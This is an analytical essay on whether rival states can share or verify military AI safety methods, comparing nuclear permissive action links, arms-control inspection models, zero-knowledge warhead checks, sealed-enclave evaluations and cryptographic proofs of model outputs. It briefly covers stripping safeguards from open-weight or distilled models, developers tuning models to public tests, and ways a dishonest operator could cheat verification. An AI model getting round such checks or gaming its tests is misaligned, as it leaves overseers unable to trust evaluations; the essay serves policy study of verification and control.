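Much alignment research is already public. Ouyang and colleagues published their preference training procedure and the approximate number of examples they used at each stage, so a rival could read about the method even if a government refused to explain it. American researchers have also collaborated on AI safety papers with researchers in China more often than with those in any other foreign country since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

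Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, reduce the value of secrecy further. A military can run such a model on its own closed network, study its internal activity, retrain it or strip out its safeguards. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

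Other estimates are larger. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions, possibly because developers had tuned their models to the public ones. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. All these figures measure capability and are weak evidence of how well the open models are aligned.

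Chinese companies also do some safety work. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working cyberattacks and deliberately reduced it (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Developers can also learn from a closed model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, found that the practice had spread from universities into mainstream industry. In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used them to build 10,750 training examples in two languages. Distillation cannot copy everything a leading model can do, and developers still need advanced computers.

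The two governments describe distillation very differently. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting restricted capabilities on an industrial scale, likly with Beijing's awareness. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. China's foreign ministry dismissed the claims as "unfounded accusations and smears", as quoted in Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). According to the November Reuters report, Chinese officials had told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against any theft of intellectual property.

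An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The documents show that the practice is common, but not how much of China's progress it explains.

Chinese military researchers use distillation too. The earlier Reuters investigation found that one army unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model for use entirely within military networks. Anthropic warned that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards. The company has a commercial reason to discourage copying, and a chatbot's safeguards are not designed to control a weapon. Still, if capability leaks more easily than alignment, a state that withholds alignment methods may face a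 rival whose systems are powerful but poorly controlled.

Published papers leave some things out. A reader of Ouyang and colleagues' paper could copy the three stages of training but would still have to learn how to spot a careless contractor or rescue a failing training run. Much of this knowledge is tacit. Armed forces also have test data that no company can collect, such as radar recordings of foreign bombers. They adapt public methods to their own weapons in secret, and the law limits what their engineers may publish.

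Withholding can protect all of these much better than it can protect a general method. A rival may also need them most, because a flaw like the one in the air-defence program comes from a particular set of recordings, and a published paper can only suggest where to look for it.

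## What the sharing of nuclear weapon safety technology shows

The United States has faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. Since the early 1960s it has shared some of its methods for controlling them with Moscow, but it refused to share coded locks with China and Pakistan. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared four of these decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that bitter rivals can share a simple safety device, but will share a complex one only if their scientists already trust each other.

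### How the locks work

The permissive action link grew out of a worry that allies could use American nuclear weapons without permission. Around 1960, American inspectors visiting bases in Germany and Turkey found foreign pilots sitting in aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs. The only visible American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German base said he would shoot a pilot who tried to take off without permission. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

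Agnew described a better solution in a 1961 memo. Engineers would bury a small coded receiver inside the bomb, where it would interrupt the arming circuits. A cable would connect the receiver to a socket that soldiers could reach. Only the right code, sent through that socket, would complete the circuits. A thief would have to take the bomb apart to bypass the receiver.

The earliest locks used codes of three or four digits, and some were purely mechanical. Later ones use up to 12 digits and disable the weapon if someone enters too many wrong codes or tries to break in. Engineers build these locks deep into the warhead, so it is hard to explain one fully without also discussing the warhead's design.

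### The Soviet Union, 1961–1963

The Kennedy administration had decided to put locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe, and it wanted the Soviet Union to do the same with its own weapons, although the Soviets had not asked for help. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. He explained the idea and its purpose but shared no blueprints, and Soviet engineers could work out their own version.

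The strongest resistance was to putting the locks on America's own weapons, because many commanders worried that a failed lock could stop them from firing when ordered to. Telling the Soviets about the idea carried much less risk, because a four-digit switch reveals almost nothing about the bomb around it. Ding writes that the Soviet Union had such locks by the end of the 1960s, though other evidence makes that date uncertain.

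### China, 1990–1999

In the 1990s China wanted help with the more advanced locks, but the United States refused. A *New York Times* report by David Sanger and William Broad, which Lewis (2007) quotes in *No PALs For Paks*, says the Clinton administration feared teaching China too much about American weapons.

American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together in 1994, on subjects such as tracking nuclear material and verifying arms control. Hecker (2026), who directed Los Alamos for much of this period, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that in civilian nuclear work the United States had been far ahead and China "eager to learn".

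The laboratory exchange ended in 1999, after a US House committee published the Cox report, which accused China of stealing secrets about America's most advanced warheads. Some of the alleged thefts dated from the 1970s and 1980s, before the exchange began. But the accusation made any nuclear cooperation with China hard to defend in Washington.

Cooperation later resumed on the narrower subject of protecting nuclear and radioactive material from terrorists. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes Stanford University's work on this with Chinese experts between 2014 and 2020. The US and Chinese governments also opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Competition between them has since derailed official work on the subject, according to the nonprofit NTI (2026), which helped hold an unofficial meeting of experts at the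 centre in July 2026.

### Pakistan, 1998–2003

The United States debated sharing nuclear security techniques with Pakistan at least twice, after Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the report that Lewis quotes, many government nuclear experts wanted to offer the locks because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the world's most vulnerable to terrorists. State Department officials ruled that the transfer would violate American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other officials worried, as they had with China, about how much the locks would reveal.

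Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable their weapons, so Pakistan might have declined the locks even if Washington had offered them.

Pakistan instead received almost $100 million in other help over six years. Reuters' *U.S. helps Pakistan protect nuclear arms* reported that the money paid for training Pakistani staff in the United States and for building a security training centre in Pakistan, which was still far from operational in 2007. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* describes the help as training and equipment, and puts it at about one percent of American aid to Pakistan in that period. The Americans could provide this help without seeing inside a Pakistani warhead.

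It was hard to tell how much the money helped. Pakistan was reluctant to reveal critical details about its arsenal, and Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) noted a growing debate over whether this reluctance had made the programme less effective. Outsiders could not judge the programme because it was classified and the *New York Times* held its story for three years, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (2007). Pakistani officials have since said that the country developed its own coded locks.

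### Russia, 1994–2007

Cooperation with Russia began before the Soviet Union collapsed. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The Americans measured the explosion by burying a cable near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed how large the explosion was. The two governments had agreed to limit the size of their tests, so they needed measurements that both would trust.

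The experiment brought together people who had spent their careers designing weapons to use against each other's countries. In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union dissolved, the directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites.

By 1994 Russia had to look after a huge arsenal during an economic collapse, and both Russia and the United States feared accidents and theft. That December they signed the agreement behind the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which allowed their weapons scientists to work together on keeping warheads safe. Because both countries still had secrets to protect, they settled security rules in advance and concentrated on general techniques rather than the designs of particular weapons.

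One joint project, TOBOS, dealt with monitoring. Monitoring suits cooperation between two nuclear powers because a sensor can record whether someone has moved or opened a container without recording how the weapon inside works. Ding, who follows the exchange until 2007, counts it as a successful transfer of complex technology.

It is harder to say how much safer Russia's weapons became. The Soviet Union and then Russia brought thousands of smaller nuclear weapons home from other countries, apparently without an accident. But they had finished most of that work before any Western help arrived, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). The Stimson Center credits the larger American aid programme known as Nunn–Lugar with eliminating more than 7,000 warheads, but this doesn't show that the remaining weapons became safer.

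### Why Ding thinks trust mattered

Ding's explanation depends on tacit knowledge. A speech can convey the idea of a four-digit lock, but a lock that disables the warhead when someone tampers with it requires more small engineering decisions than a manual can cover. Someone who has built one has to answer questions, look at what the other side's engineers have tried, and notice mistakes they don't know they are making.

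These conversations are risky because a helpful answer may also reveal a secret. Scientists who have worked together before know which subjects to avoid and can better judge why a colleague is asking. The recipient also has to believe that the advice is honest and that the device contains no kill switch. Ding therefore considers earlier joint work "crucial to building the trust" that scientists need (quoted in Wang, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*).

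Scientists can reduce the risk of sharing through a practice called negative guidance. The recipients describe what they plan to do, and the other side's experts say only whether they are on the right track. American scientists helped France with its nuclear weapons this way in the 1970s. The French did the designing, so the Americans did not have to hand over their own designs.

Even so, these hints add up, since 20 yes-or-no answers can in principle distinguish about a million possibilities. The other side may also learn something from an expert's hesitation. Negative guidance therefore works best when both sides limit the number and subject of the questions beforehand.

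### How well the four cases support the theory

| Case | Technology | Earlier joint work by scientists | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Simple | Little | Shared the idea |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Little before 1994 | Refused |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Little | Refused the locks but gave other help |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Substantial | Shared |

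The theory fits all four cases, but so do other explanations. Russia in the 1990s was poor, wanted American help, and was no longer the enemy it had been. The United States may have shared complex technology because it feared Russia less, and the friendship between scientists may have been a result of better relations as well as a cause. The 1988 experiment is some evidence for Ding's theory because the Soviet Union still existed and each side had thousands of warheads ready for use against the other, but relations were already improving by then.

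The Non-Proliferation Treaty may explain why the United States refused to give Pakistan the locks. Hostility alone does not, because Pakistan was an American partner against al-Qaeda after 2001. The treaty forbids helping any country outside its five recognised nuclear powers to acquire nuclear weapons, and Pakistan is outside that group. China and Russia are both in the group, so the treaty does not explain why the United States treated them differently. Hostility towards China and legal limits on help to Pakistan would together explain both refusals without any reference to tacit knowledge.

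China is also an incomplete test of the theory, because the Cox report ended the exchange between Chinese and American scientists after about five years. If the theory is right, continued work might eventually have made it possible to share locks. The episode also showed that a political scandal can end cooperation whatever the scientists think of each other.

Four cases would be too few to separate these causes even if the causes overlapped less. The United States decided whether to share in all four, so its laws, secrecy rules and politics may have shaped every decision. The only simple device in the comparison was shared with the Soviet Union, so the comparison includes no rival that asked for a simple device and was refused. Ding has good evidence that earlier contact can help, but much weaker evidence that complex technology cannot be shared without it.

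### Did the Soviet Union and China fit the locks?

In September 1991, Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet expert on nuclear targeting, and Bruce Blair, an American specialist, told a Senate subcommittee that all Soviet long-range weapons had electronic locks that opened only with codes from the leadership (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup*, 1991). American submarine missiles had no such locks at the time.

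The evidence on the smaller battlefield weapons is less certain. Pavlov said they had fewer locks. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Are Suitcase Nukes on the Loose* describes most of them as having built-in electronic combination locks, though small portable bombs intended for sabotage reportedly did not.

It is much less clear when the Soviets introduced these locks, or whether McNaughton's speech influenced that decision. Podvig writes that early Soviet weapons had no such locks and that the locks came "much later", but he gives no date. He warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary and rests largely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote in his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004) that the Soviets never had permissive action links and relied on people watching other people. His claim is hard to reconcile with the 1991 testimony.

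The Soviet Union needed locks less at first, because it stored warheads separately from missiles under the control of a special branch of the military. In the second half of the 1960s it began installing warheads on missiles in silos and handing control to the missile crews. Locks would have been more useful after this change, which makes Ding's date plausible but does not confirm it. The change also gave the Soviets a reason to develop locks without prompting from Washington. Podvig reports that Soviet engineers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

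China is even harder to assess because Beijing has published no detailed account of how it locks its warheads, so outsiders rely on indirect evidence. For a long time, China could control its warheads without sophisticated locks because it traditionally kept most of them apart from its missiles. This history therefore doesn't establish how many accidents, if any, resulted from withholding the technology, or even whether China ended up without it.

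### Locks and readiness for war

RAND noted that American policymakers feared better locks might lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. A government that trusts its locks may take its warheads out of guarded storage and attach them to missiles or send them to scattered bases.

The American experience partly supports this fear. Military commanders dropped their opposition to the locks partly because locks gave them more freedom. In a crisis, they could spread weapons out, making them harder for an enemy to destroy or capture, while still preventing unauthorized use. Spreading weapons out can reduce the pressure on a state to fire first, but it also puts more warheads in more places and may look like preparation for war.

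The Soviet Union may have introduced locks and raised readiness at about the same time. That would fit the policymakers' fear, but the new missiles alone can explain the higher readiness.

A lock may also matter less than how a state plans to use its weapons. Podvig argues that the most important protection against a Soviet launch on a false alarm was perhaps the decision not to fire until enemy warheads had exploded. Soviet operators also knew that their warning systems were unreliable and tended to doubt them. More reliable systems might have made them less doubtful.

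People also mattered during the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991. Pavlov said the safeguards would have stopped the plotters from firing long-range missiles. Blair said the three commanders whose forces operated the weapons had also agreed among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters. He found it "unsettling" that so much had depended on these three men. A state that gives its rival a lock therefore needs to ask who will hold the codes and how the rival will deploy its weapons.

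### Military AI as a simple lock

The closest AI equivalent to the early locks is probably a recall receiver that works separately from a drone's AI. An American official could announce in a speech that every American drone has one and explain why. Chinese engineers could then design their own, without using American parts or worrying about a hidden kill switch. The announcement would reveal little about how the drones find targets.

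Other simple ideas include requiring two different kinds of sensor to agree before a missile battery labels an aircraft hostile, and testing a program on recordings from places not covered in its training data. A competent engineer could understand either from a short description. If Ding is right, rivals could share these ideas without first building much trust.

But some simple advice about AI reveals more than McNaughton's speech did. He could explain what a lock was for without hinting at how to open an American one, whereas a state that warned a rival about transponders could expose a flaw in its own air defences.

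The rival may also already know the simple ideas. A speech in 1962 could reveal something new about a secret technology, but researchers now publish many basic methods for testing and controlling AI. A similar speech today may add little except evidence that the speaker's military takes those methods seriously.

### Military AI as a complex lock

Correcting a flaw that nobody has identified is more like building a tamper-resistant lock. Engineers would have to examine the radar program's training recordings and internal activity, and try several repairs. They might notice an odd result because they had seen something similar in another weapon. This work would require tacit knowledge, and each side would learn a good deal about the other's air defences.

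The same is true of training an AI agent not to bypass an order to stop. Unlike a recall receiver, this restraint would be part of the model, as the later locks are part of the warhead. Anyone helping to build it would have to know what the model can do and how its developers trained it.

Negative guidance might make this kind of help less dangerous. Chinese engineers could describe a plan for testing whether a drone obeys recall orders, and American engineers could say whether it missed a serious problem without explaining how they knew. But the Americans would learn from the description how the Chinese test their drones, and if they said the plan had missed a problem, the Chinese might infer that an American drone had once had it.

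### Where the comparison fails

Software is much easier to copy than a lock. If the United States had given another country one lock, that country would still have had to manufacture thousands more and fit each one into a warhead. A testing program can reach every air-defence battery in a day. Sharing software is therefore cheaper and faster, but mistakes are harder to contain because the recipient can use the program on other weapons or pass it to an ally.

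AI software also changes more often than nuclear weapon locks did. In 1981, almost 20 years after the first locks, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical ones. A military may retrain an AI system several times a year, and any update could undo an earlier repair. If each update had a 10 percent chance of bringing a flaw back, to use an invented figure, the chance of it returning at least once in 12 updates would be about 72 percent. A single speech or visit would not be enough, so even a simple technique might require the long-term contact that Ding associates with complex ones.

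Frequent updates can also make sharing less risky, because an enemy gains much less from learning about a flaw once the state has corrected it in all its batteries. This only helps if the state finishes installing the correction before disclosing the flaw.

The gap between the two countries is different too. The United States was well ahead of China in nuclear technology in the 1990s, so it was fairly clear which country would learn from the other. In AI, the best Chinese models are only months behind American ones on some measures. Chinese engineers may have less to gain from American help, and American officials may fear that a small leak would end their country's lead. Two countries at a similar level could also learn from each other, but none of Ding's four cases tests this possibility.

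There is also less agreement about what an AI accident would look like. Everyone could picture an accidental nuclear explosion, and most people could see why it would be bad for both sides. Ding told Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research, that preventive work on AI is difficult partly because nobody has a comparably concrete accident in mind. In the interview with Wang, he gave the example of a military drone that enters contested waters by accident or because it was hacked. That could start a crisis, but a government could deny or dismiss it much more easily than a nuclear explosion.

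Finally, a lock is easier to test than an AI system's alignment. The weapon should not arm without the right code, and engineers can try to defeat the lock in every way they can think of. An AI system can pass its tests and still fail, as the air-defence program did. A state could therefore receive excellent help with alignment and remain unsure how much safer its weapons had become.

### Which scientists would have to meet

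For AI, Ding advises building contacts between scientists now, so that they already know each other if their governments later decide to share safety techniques. Such contacts have few drawbacks compared with sharing the techniques themselves, and the nuclear cases give some reason to think that they help. He does not assume that China is the less careful partner. He told Schmidt Sciences that China has a "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power, although that is weak evidence of how careful its military is.

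The scientists needed to share safety techniques for military AI may be hard to bring together. Those who measured the explosions in 1988 worked on nuclear weapons, and some of their laboratories later joined the warhead exchange. The Americans and Chinese who write AI safety papers together have built some trust, but most of them do not design missile batteries. The engineers who do may never have met anyone from the other side, and their governments have strong reasons to prevent such meetings.

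## How a state could prove control without revealing strength

A state that shares no safety methods may still want to convince a rival that its military AI is under control. The rival would then have less reason to fear an accident, or to neglect safety in order to keep up. Any state can promise to be careful, so the rival would need evidence, such as error rates or a list of failed tests. But that evidence could also show the rival how to attack the system.

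### Why inspection can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute many failed attempts to limit weapons to a problem with inspections. Inspectors must see enough to be sure the other state is complying, but if they see too much, their government may gain more by exploiting what they learned than by keeping the agreement.

In the 1990s, for example, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman argue that it kept inspectors out because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This secrecy helped make Iraq look guilty, so the inspections never reassured other governments, which contributed to the war of 2003.

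Coe and Vaynman set out the logic in a formal model. One state may secretly build weapons. The other watches for signs of this and can respond with an attack or an arms race, which would be costly for both. Under a deal, the watching state offers better terms and the other does not arm. Leaving out the model's discount for later gains and losses, cheating does not pay if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ (λ × G) − k

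λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding conflict, which is the most the cheating state could lose. G is what the cheating state would gain by becoming armed, and k is the cost of trying.

Suppose, with invented figures, that λ is 0.1, S is 20, G is 60 and k is 1. The deal then holds if the chance of detection is at least 17 percent. If G doubles to 120, the chance has to be at least 50 percent, so a state has to watch its rival more closely when the rival could gain more by cheating.

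Openness also has an upper limit. The more inspectors learn, the better their government would do in a war, and beyond some point it would prefer to attack or build up its own forces. A deal is possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating is within that limit. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states may arm.

If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the upper limit would disappear. In the model, the two states could then always reach a deal, even if cheating was very tempting. This is the theoretical case for inventing such an inspection.

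Military AI would probably be hard to inspect without exposing secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect this problem to be worst for weapons that are small, quick to produce, spread over many sites or similar to civilian products, and for sites that hold other secrets. A targeting program fits most of this description. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers managed to limit little besides large warships, which they could count through espionage, but a state can't count a rival's software from a distance.

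However, the model fits AI safety imperfectly. It concerns a state that cheats on purpose, whereas a state with an unsafe program may not know it is unsafe. The model also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm, but a sound AI system could fail a badly designed test. An agreement would therefore need a way to repeat or dispute a result before anyone treated it as proof of bad faith.

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

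Nuclear inspectors face an extreme version of this problem. Before a state dismantles a warhead, inspectors may need to confirm that it is real, but almost any measurement that could identify it would also reveal secrets of its design. One solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead, hides the data and shows only a green or red light. Both sides must trust the device, the warhead's owner not to be exposed by a leak and the inspectors not to be deceived by a rigged result.

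In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a way to verify a warhead without recording secret information about its design. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that a test item matches a reference warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine.

The procedure sends neutrons through each object towards an array of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the owner secretly preloads each detector with the difference between an agreed total and the count a real warhead would produce. The table gives invented counts for three detectors and a total of 5,000, the maximum the researchers used in their simulations.

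| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons that pass through a real warhead | 1,200 | 3,400 | 2,000 |
| Counts that the owner loads beforehand | 3,800 | 1,600 | 3,000 |
| Total if the test item is real | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Total if the item lacks some plutonium near detector 3 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,600 |

The inspectors see only the final totals. If the item is real, every detector shows about 5,000, so the picture is blank. Random variation typically shifts a total by about 71, the square root of 5,000. An excess of 600 is more than eight times that, so the item is not a match.

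A dishonest owner could try to load the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two arrays, and the inspectors choose at random which one to use on the reference warhead and which on the test item. If the owner has tailored one array to the fake, the inspectors have a 50 percent chance of putting it on the wrong object and seeing a mismatch. The chance of escaping detection through five rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. In a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 95 percent after the fifth round.

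An earlier version hid the counts with random numbers. Suppose a detector counts from 0 to 7 and then starts again at 0. If it starts at 5 and registers 4 neutrons, it shows 1, and someone who does not know the starting number cannot work out the count. The inspectors would compare two detectors that had started at the same secret number. In simulations by Glaser, Barak and Goldston (*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, 2012), this method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium.

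Researchers then built a working version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). It makes the comparison with detectors that contain tiny droplets, which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The detectors have no electronics for either side to tamper with. The experiment used test objects, not warheads, so it showed that the physics works but not that two militaries would accept it. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) proposed a different method that also protects the design without electronics or software.

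The comparison with AI is limited because the warhead check establishes that two objects are the same, not that either is safe. For software, sameness is much easier to establish than safety, because a computer can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the program. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable measurement can detect an AI system's harmful outcomes before they happen.

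### Rules, safety cases and demonstrations

A state can start by publishing its rules for military AI and the tests that each system must pass. A rival may later be able to show that the state broke a rule, but it cannot tell from the published documents whether the state ever ran the tests on a particular air-defence unit.

A safety case is more informative because it connects claims to evidence. For the air-defence battery, the main claim might be that it will not fire at an airliner in peacetime. The case might support this with narrower claims: that the program rarely labels civilian tracks hostile, that the officer has ninety seconds to decide, and that the battery cannot fire without his approval. The rival's engineers could look for gaps, for example by asking what happens if an airliner's transponder fails.

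The safety case could reveal too much even without the test data. An attacker who knows that the officer takes ninety seconds may plan to arrive within sixty. If the state wrote only that the officer has "enough time", the safety case would be harmless but much less convincing.

A state could demonstrate control by flying 20 drones over its own waters and letting visiting officers from the rival state decide which to recall and when. Their choices would have to be unpredictable, or the host could specially prepare a few drones. The nuclear inspectors choose between detector arrays at random for the same reason.

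A rival's observers could learn about the drones' speed or radio links while watching the host call them back, so the host might use an older model or keep the observers at a distance. Recall is still a good capability to demonstrate because it reveals little about how a drone finds its targets. Target recognition is much worse, since a convincing demonstration would show the rival what the system can and cannot recognize.

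### Tests in a sealed facility

For target recognition, the two states could write tests together, run them where neither could see the other's secrets, and release only a "pass" or "fail". Companies have already tried something similar with a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The test hid the questions from Google and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from the testers (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026, *Double Blind Evals*).

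They used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also uses secret numbers that its manufacturer put there to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Outsiders can check the signature and the fingerprint before sending anything confidential.

Google sent the model into the enclave through one encrypted channel, and the test questions arrived through another. The questions came from a reserve set that no AI model had processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff at AVERI, an American institute that audits AI, decrypted the answers and judged them. For a weapon, the judging would have to happen inside the enclave, because detailed answers about radar tracks would reveal how the weapon recognises aircraft.

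The pilot ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. An earlier trial in 2024, with the British AI safety institute and Anthropic, used the much older GPT-2 and only five test items. Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing cost. They also say the largest models would need many protected chips working together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that protected computing on AI chips did not yet support this, and warned that an attacker might extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing.

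For rival states, the biggest weakness is the need to trust the equipment. The enclave is secure only if the chip's manufacturer and the computer's owner do not work together to break it. In the pilot, the chips were American and ran in Google's own data centre. Google also helped to verify the signature, and some of its code could not be inspected. AVERI accepted this arrangement, but the Chinese military probably would not.

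One response is to design equipment that does not depend on a single trusted chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI computers so that both sides can check it later, but the design is still only schematic. Another is to allow physical access. Scher and Thiergart wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that inspections of data centres can often substitute for them.

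A military version might use a guarded room and ordinary computers. The host could bring ten identical machines, and the visitors could pick nine at random to take apart and use the tenth for the test. If the host had rigged one machine, it would have only a 10 percent chance of being used in the test. Bucknall and colleagues note that the Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar fear by letting the observed country inspect the other side's aircraft before a flight or supply its own.

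The states would also have to agree on who sees the test questions. If the questions are hidden from the host, as in Google's pilot, a rival could include tracks of its own bombers and learn from the result whether the battery recognises them. If the host sees the questions in advance, it can train its program on them. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such training, deliberate or accidental, in about half of 31 language models.

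Ordering the steps carefully could reduce both problems. The host would first hand over its program's fingerprint, so that it could not change the program unnoticed. Each side would then put 5,000 radar tracks into a common pool and remove any of the other's tracks that it found suspicious. Finally, a random draw would select 3,000 tracks for the test. No one is publicly known to have run such a procedure on a military system.

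### Cryptographic proofs about a model

A cryptographic proof could make the sealed room unnecessary. The state would publish a commitment to its program, a kind of fingerprint that does not reveal the program. It would then run the program on a test at home and send the rival a proof that the committed program produced the stated answer.

These proofs work on larger models than they did two years ago. In 2024 researchers could prove the output of language models with up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of a 32-billion-parameter model on a text of 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text). The proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, more than 40 times as long as running the model. At that speed, proofs for 3,000 tests would take about 77 hours.

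Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the model, and a rival could reconstruct secret weights after about 19,000 of them. Seven rounds of 3,000 tests would produce 21,000 proofs if every test had its own. Anthropic has built a system called FlashProve that hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles a model that has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token.

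Both systems prove the output of a simplified version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's main test, this version chose the same next token as the original 86 percent of the time. A military would therefore have to field the simplified version for the proof to apply to the model it uses.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by checking random samples of the original computation and allowing for rounding errors. With the default settings, a dishonest operator could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. These settings may be enough to catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but they would not reassure an enemy. Stricter settings could reduce the share an operator could skip to 10 percent, but would make each proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

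*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single run that proved sampled layers of a model with 70 billion parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers proofs about training for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Proofs of training might eventually let a state show that it had trained a radar program on recordings of airliners with silent transponders, without revealing them.

| What researchers have built | Size of the largest model | Main limit for rival states |
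|---|---|---|
| Sealed test by Trask and colleagues | Size not given; ran on one chip | Both sides must trust the hardware |
| Full proof by Solberg | 32 billion parameters | Repeated proofs reveal the weights |
| Full proof by Anthropic, hiding the weights | About 400 billion, 16 billion used per token | Proves a simplified version |
| Sampled proof in *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion | One run; checks only part of the computation |
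| Proof of training in *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | Shows how a model was trained, not how it behaves |

All of these tests used language models. A radar classifier is probably far smaller, so the computation needed to prove its output may not be the main difficulty. The proof would still not cover radar tracks that nobody had tested. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) described methods for checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI as nascent, and noted that data centres might be hidden. The mathematics has since advanced quickly, but it cannot detect a weapon that a state has not declared.

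### What 3,000 successes would show

Suppose the sealed test presents the air-defence program with 3,000 civilian tracks and the program labels none of them hostile. The rival can then say with 95 percent confidence that the program's true error rate is below about 0.1 percent, though not that it is zero. If the rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of getting through all 3,000 tracks without an error would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, which is about 5 percent.

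After n independent trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. Twenty successful drone recalls rule out only failure rates above about 14 percent. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit from 0.10 percent to about 0.16 percent.

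Even an error rate of 0.1 percent may be too high. If the battery tracked 500 airliners a day, it could label one hostile every two days, and safety would depend on the officer catching the mistake.

The trials also have to be independent. Engineers could produce 3,000 tracks by making 100 slightly different versions of each of 30 recordings. If the program reacts the same way to every version of a recording, the test counts as only about 30 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 10 percent.

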